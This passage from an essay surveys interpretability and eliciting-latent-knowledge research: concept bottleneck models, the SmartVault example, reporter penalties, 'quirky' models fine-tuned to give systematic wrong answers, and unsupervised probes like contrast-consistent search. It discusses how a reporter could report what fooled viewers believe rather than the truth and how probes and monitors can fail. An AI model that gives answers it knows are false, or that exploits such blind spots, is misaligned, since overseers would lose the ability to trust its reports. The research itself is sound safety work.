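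Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how a missing concept related to the known ones. Suppose the right answer depends on x + u, where x is known and u is missing. If u tends to equal 0.5x, the sum tends to be 1.5x, which a model can estimate from x alone. If u tends to equal −0.5x, the two partly cancel and the sum tends to be only 0.5x. In the datasets with this kind of conflict, CBMs predicted both the answers and the known concepts less accurately. The unrestricted networks did about equally well whether the missing concept reinforced the known ones or conflicted with them, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder. The frustration score was higher in the datasets with conflict, as expected.

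The language test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both go with intense sentiment, so intensity is the frustrating concept. The vision test used photographs of gulls and terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tests, frustration between the two known concepts was lower in a CBM that also had the third concept than in one without it.

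The p-value was 0.0488 for both, just under the usual threshold, and the ten measurements behind each came from overlapping parts of one dataset. More importantly, Parisini and colleagues already had labels for the "missing" concepts and had withheld them. The tests therefore show that supplying a suitable concept reduces frustration, but not that the score can lead people to a concept nobody has thought of. The score can point to a direction in the autoencoder, but someone still has to work out what the direction means, as with the unlabelled concepts in Steerling-8B.

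A low score doesn't guarantee that the list of concepts is complete either. On the simulated flat Earth, depth still affected the right answer, but it was unrelated to the known distances and so wasn't expected to cause frustration. The test also assumes that the autoencoder has found the relevant direction and that people have enough correct answers to train the unrestricted network.

### New words for machine concepts

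Describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one. Schut gives this as a reason why novelty is hard to judge, and suggests that a truly new concept may need a new term. People already coin words, such as "doomscrolling", to talk to each other. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, coin words for communicating with language models.

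A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add one new word and train only its embedding, using examples of the concept. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word. In their experiments, new words could control flattery, incorrect answers, text length and more complex concepts from *AxBench*.

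The researchers also asked the models what the words meant. For the word they had trained on incorrect answers, one explanation was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A wrong answer can be complete and coherent, so this isn't quite the same concept. The explanation may be inaccurate, or the model may have learned something slightly different from what they intended.

Hewitt and colleagues check such explanations by putting them in the prompt and measuring whether they control the intended concept. If an explanation does, it captures something that affects the model's behavior. But some of the explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", the researchers' term for words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. An explanation can therefore pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

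These experiments show that people can give a model a word for a concept they already have, such as flattery or wrong answers. Creating a word for a model's concept that people lack requires examples of that concept. The chess prototypes could provide them, since Schut and colleagues selected the prototypes using a vector from AlphaZero's search, without human labels. A language model could learn a new word from such examples, but people would still have to learn what it means. Chess players can check their understanding against AlphaZero's moves.

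## Would the translation hold when the model knows more than its labellers?

People overseeing a model that knows more than they do may have nothing like AlphaZero's moves to check against, even for concepts they understand well. In the SmartVault example, everyone knows what "the diamond is in the vault" means, but after a clever enough theft, nobody could tell whether it was true. CAVs and bottleneck units learn from labelled examples, and people can't supply correct labels for such cases.

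### The argument from labels

Suppose a model has one variable, T, for whether the diamond is in the vault, and another, H, for whether a person who saw the camera footage would say it was.

| Case | T | H | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A thief takes it in full view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | 0 | 1 | None that anyone can trust |

The argument that Christiano and colleagues make about reporters applies to any method that learns a concept from human labels:

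1. People can reliably label only the cases they can judge.
2. In all of those cases, T and H have the same value.
3. Training compares outputs with labels, so a probe that reads T and a probe that reads H get the same score.
4. Which one training finds must therefore depend on something other than the labels, such as which is easier to learn.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and H would fit mistaken labels better than T. If fake footage misled the labellers in 5 of 1,000 cases, H would match all 1,000 labels and T would match only 995.

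A CAV could easily end up following H. Suppose the model stores T in a unit that takes the values 0 and 1, and H in a unit that takes the values 0 and 2. The labelled examples have activations of (1, 2) with the diamond and (0, 0) without it, so the difference of means is (1, 2). Along this vector, the two groups score 5 and 0, with a boundary halfway at 2.5. The faked theft has an activation of (0, 2) and scores 4, so the CAV wrongly classifies the diamond as present. If T had the larger range instead, the same labels would give the vector (2, 1), the faked theft would score 1, and the CAV would be right.

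A bottleneck unit named "the diamond is in the vault" learns from the same labels, and training on the model's task may also push it towards H. Suppose the model has to predict whether people will approve of a plan. They will approve of the theft with faked footage because they still see the diamond on the screen. A unit that follows H helps the model predict this, but one that follows T doesn't. A person can't fix the unit by intervening either, because they also see the diamond on the screen and leave the value at 1.

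Labels from someone who knows more than the viewers would help. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted operator who stages thefts and then labels them. The camera's software might have 100 known flaws. If the operator exploits flaw 9, a viewer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so training on the operator's label penalises a reporter that copies the viewer. But a reporter could still match the operator's labels by predicting what a person would believe after checking all 100 flaws, and it would miss any theft that exploits a flaw nobody knows about.

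AI assistants could teach people about more flaws, but the model might still learn faster than people do. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. The second could take far more compute to train, and they want a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the original model.

### Would a linear probe avoid the problem?

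A reporter that imitates a person has to work out what that person would conclude from the footage. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), argues that such independent reasoning is the real problem with this human simulator. Even without any wish to please people, the simulator fails on questions that are too hard for its own reasoning, because it answers from that reasoning instead of reading the predictor. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it can't do that reasoning itself and has to read its answer from the predictor.

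But if the model already represents H, a linear probe can read H as easily as T. The same essay notes that the predictor may encode what people think, and that this may be easier to translate than the truth. Representing what people think may be of little use to a network that predicts camera footage, but it is very useful to a language model because people's beliefs shape what they write. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect language models to benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

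The restriction could even rule out the right answer if the predictor has a single unit for H but represents T only by whether two variables are equal.

### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for properties other than accuracy that would favour the direct translator, which answers from T, over the human simulator, which answers with H. For each property, they tried to imagine a model for which it would fail to do this. The failure only had to be possible, because they wanted a method that works however the model works internally.

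Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator, which needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts, over the human simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the mapping may grow as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, counting the people in a room means getting from fields to atoms to molecules to bodies. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so it could eventually be the simpler of the two.

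A penalty on computation time might work better, because the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, whereas the human simulator has to infer its answer from the footage. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even a lookup may be slow, and the training questions may require little human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive and think a training set with hard enough problems might still give the direct translator an advantage.

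"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a penalty for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, and the picture later tears. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft happens, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether a viewer will see the tear.

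A more careful thief defeats this penalty by first tampering with the camera to always show the diamond in place, then stealing the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops once either is settled will answer "yes" too early.

Two other ideas face similar counterexamples. A direct translator works with only one predictor, so training could penalize reporters that work with many. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. Training could also compare answers across similar cases, such as two nearly identical thefts, only one of which is obvious. A human simulator could then learn to keep its answers consistent, though Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from watertight.

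Analysts can already apply crude versions of the three main penalties by using a linear probe, which is simple and fast, and attaching it to an early layer. The counterexamples show that this might fail, but not that real networks behave in these ways. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method would work even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Making the model use human concepts

None of these penalties changes the predictor. A more direct approach would be to train the predictor itself to use human concepts. Designers could reward it for having an internal structure that people find easy to study, with separate neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors. This is close to a concept bottleneck, but it would apply to the whole network rather than one layer.

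The obvious objection is that requiring a predictor to use human concepts may make it less accurate, because the best way to predict the world may use concepts that nobody can follow. A developer who insists on human concepts could then lose out to competitors who don't. Changing the reporter instead is cheaper. If the reporter costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling its cost adds only a tenth of the predictor's training cost.

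How much performance the predictor would lose is an empirical question, and developers might accept a small loss if they could agree to share it. Steerling-8B's concept module seems to reduce performance only slightly, but the model also has unnamed concepts and a residual, so we can't infer from it how much performance a model would lose by using human concepts alone.

Even if this were easy to do, it might not work, because rewarding interesting neurons could produce neurons that only look interesting. The model could have a clear "diamond" unit but do the relevant computation elsewhere. Its designers would need to reward units for playing the right role in the computation, and there is no good definition of that role yet. Some bottlenecks classify well with random strings as concepts, so predictions can pass through named units even when the names don't describe what the units represent.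 A model could also depend heavily on its "diamond" unit while that unit represents H.

### The case for optimism

The same ambiguity exists in ordinary machine learning, where it usually does little harm. Many other rules would fit a set of labelled cat and dog photographs, but classifiers still learn something close to the difference between cats and dogs. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but they worry that nobody has shown that it must.

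*Alignment By Default*, an essay on how AI might come to share human values without special measures, gives a reason to expect simple translations. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain trees, but it wouldn't have a simple variable for "tree". Many neural networks do have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. The essay explains that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters far away. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no detectable difference to a distant observer. Networks can't track every such detail, so they have to use summaries.

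If a network already has a simple variable for a concept, a learner with access to the network can use that variable to predict people's labels. This works only if the labels are good enough to point to the concept but too noisy for the learner to model how people produce them. According to the essay, there may be no labels that meet both conditions. Random mistakes make the labelling process harder to copy, but consistent mistakes, such as believing faked footage, reward a learner for copying people.

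The essay gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would develop a simple representation of human values. If they do, it gives only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would lead a system to use that representation. So even on this optimistic account, the network is more likely to contain the right concept than labels are to pick it out.

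The theorem in *Natural Latents* supports the claim that some concepts will match. If both agents' variables meet its conditions, each variable determines the other, so translation works in both directions. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents make the same predictions about the relevant observations, and a model that knows more than its labellers will predict some of them better. They also note that variables meeting the conditions don't always exist.

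H may itself be a natural abstraction. If two people watch the same footage, either person's reaction is usually enough to infer what viewers in general would say. Given that general response, one person's reaction adds little information about the other's. The theorem's two conditions then hold approximately for H, so a network could have a simple variable for H for the same reason it has one for "tree".

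### Could a method come with a guarantee?

Someone guarding a real diamond would want more than a good chance that the reporter is honest. But there is an argument that no method can provide a useful guarantee. Imagine a method that takes correct labels for a set of easy cases and always finds a reporter with two properties:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- Generalization: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

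Any new "yes" must be correct, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If each run adds new cases, they may be able to continue until the reporter can judge every case, including very strange ones.

Suppose a surgical plan would turn a dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules, and the question is whether the dog would be healthy. Its organs would all look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. To judge both cases correctly, a reporter would need information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds. Its labels contain only plain facts and don't supply that information, so a method with both properties probably can't exist.

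This is not a proof. Repeating the method adds no information, so it could only draw out what the first labels already implied, and the main dispute is over how much they imply. The reporter could also answer "unclear" in strange cases. An AI that chose only plans with a clear "yes" could still protect the diamond, but the process would stop long before it covered everything.

The conclusion also depends on an absolute guarantee. If each new label had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that 100 labels were all correct would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Endless progress also need not be useful, since each round might only add one more blank frame to the end of the same footage. The argument therefore leaves open whether a probe could be right most of the time, which researchers can test.

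### Probes on models that give false answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models that sometimes give wrong answers although they represent the right ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it mentioned Bob. When checking addition, for instance, a model given a prompt that mentions Bob should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

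In the main test, linear probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and evaluated on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. In training, "this is correct" and "the model will say this is correct" fit the labels equally well. They differ only when Bob is in the prompt, just as T and H differ only when the footage is fake.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answers. On Bob's hard questions, the best method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the training and test questions were similarly difficult, it recovered 89%. The share recovered varied by dataset. It was 92% for review sentiment but only 40% for science questions, and on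 two other datasets the gap was too small to give a meaningful percentage.

Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. This gives some practical support to penalizing late variables, despite the counterexample.

They also tried to detect false answers without translating them. A detector learned what probe outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an area under the curve of 0.95. The detector probably wasn't responding only to the names, because it did worse on datasets where the model gave similar answers for Alice and Bob.

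The experiment resembles the superhuman case in that the model's output is false and the questions are harder than those in training. But people know the answers to all the questions, since otherwise nobody could have scored the probes. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, which fine-tuning added to models that had already learned a great deal about the world. In most of the models, fine-tuning made only small changes to the weights. In the models the researchers compared, the best method recovered 76% of the gap after these small changes and 69% when they fine-tuned all the weights.

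Most importantly, the probe here could have learned what the model would say instead of what is true. In the SmartVault, it could instead learn what a careful person would believe, which a model might represent quite differently. Mallen and colleagues rightly point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. But a probe that had learned what a careful person would believe would make the same mistakes as people.

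### Finding truth without labels

If labels allow a probe to learn H, it may seem better to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and a probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

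[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards confident answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, so that both answers seem true, the loss is 1.13. The hope is that few things in a model besides its knowledge behave like this.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. For example, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions a banana, and does the reverse for all others, has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe would learn such a property, so they tested whether one would on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

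In one experiment, prompts about film reviews ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two simpler unsupervised methods and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search learned to detect which word was there.

A more realistic test added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion on the text, through earlier examples showing that she dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods remained accurate.

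These results suggest that a character's opinion can be easier to find in a model than the truth. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the test with stated opinions, the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. People could supply those labels because they knew the right answers even where Alice was wrong, but they couldn't do so where only the model knows the answer.

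Mallen and colleagues also found little benefit from training without labels. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they used all the questions.

### When another feature stands out more

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature in the data. They tested unsupervised methods and a probe trained on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger. In one experiment, the methods were applied to Llama 3.1 8B to identify correct solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually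 changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Another experiment used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When used to identify the accurate statements, nearly all the methods produced results that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The labels on the easy task couldn't have prevented this, because comparisons of numbers have no political leaning, so a probe trained on them can't learn to ignore it.

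The easy-to-hard probe did better at distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones, a task closer to real oversight. With Llama 3.1 70B, it had an area under the curve of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With the smaller Llama model, however, the easy-to-hard probe scored only 0.67.

The methods' confidence also gave little indication of when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, it was about as high for the value judgements as for the maths. Combining several probes, or adding easy labels to an unsupervised method, helped only in some cases.

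*Probing the Geometry of Truth* is more hopeful, and presents the success of its probes, which needed few labels, as a sign that probing may help with ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model on labels from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. But no label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could extrapolate either to the truth or to what an unusually careful person would believe.

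All these experiments rely on people knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a real failure could therefore go unnoticed. If someone used a probe to look for crimes that people would miss, they would have no correct labels to test it on, and a probe that had learned H would not flag those crimes.
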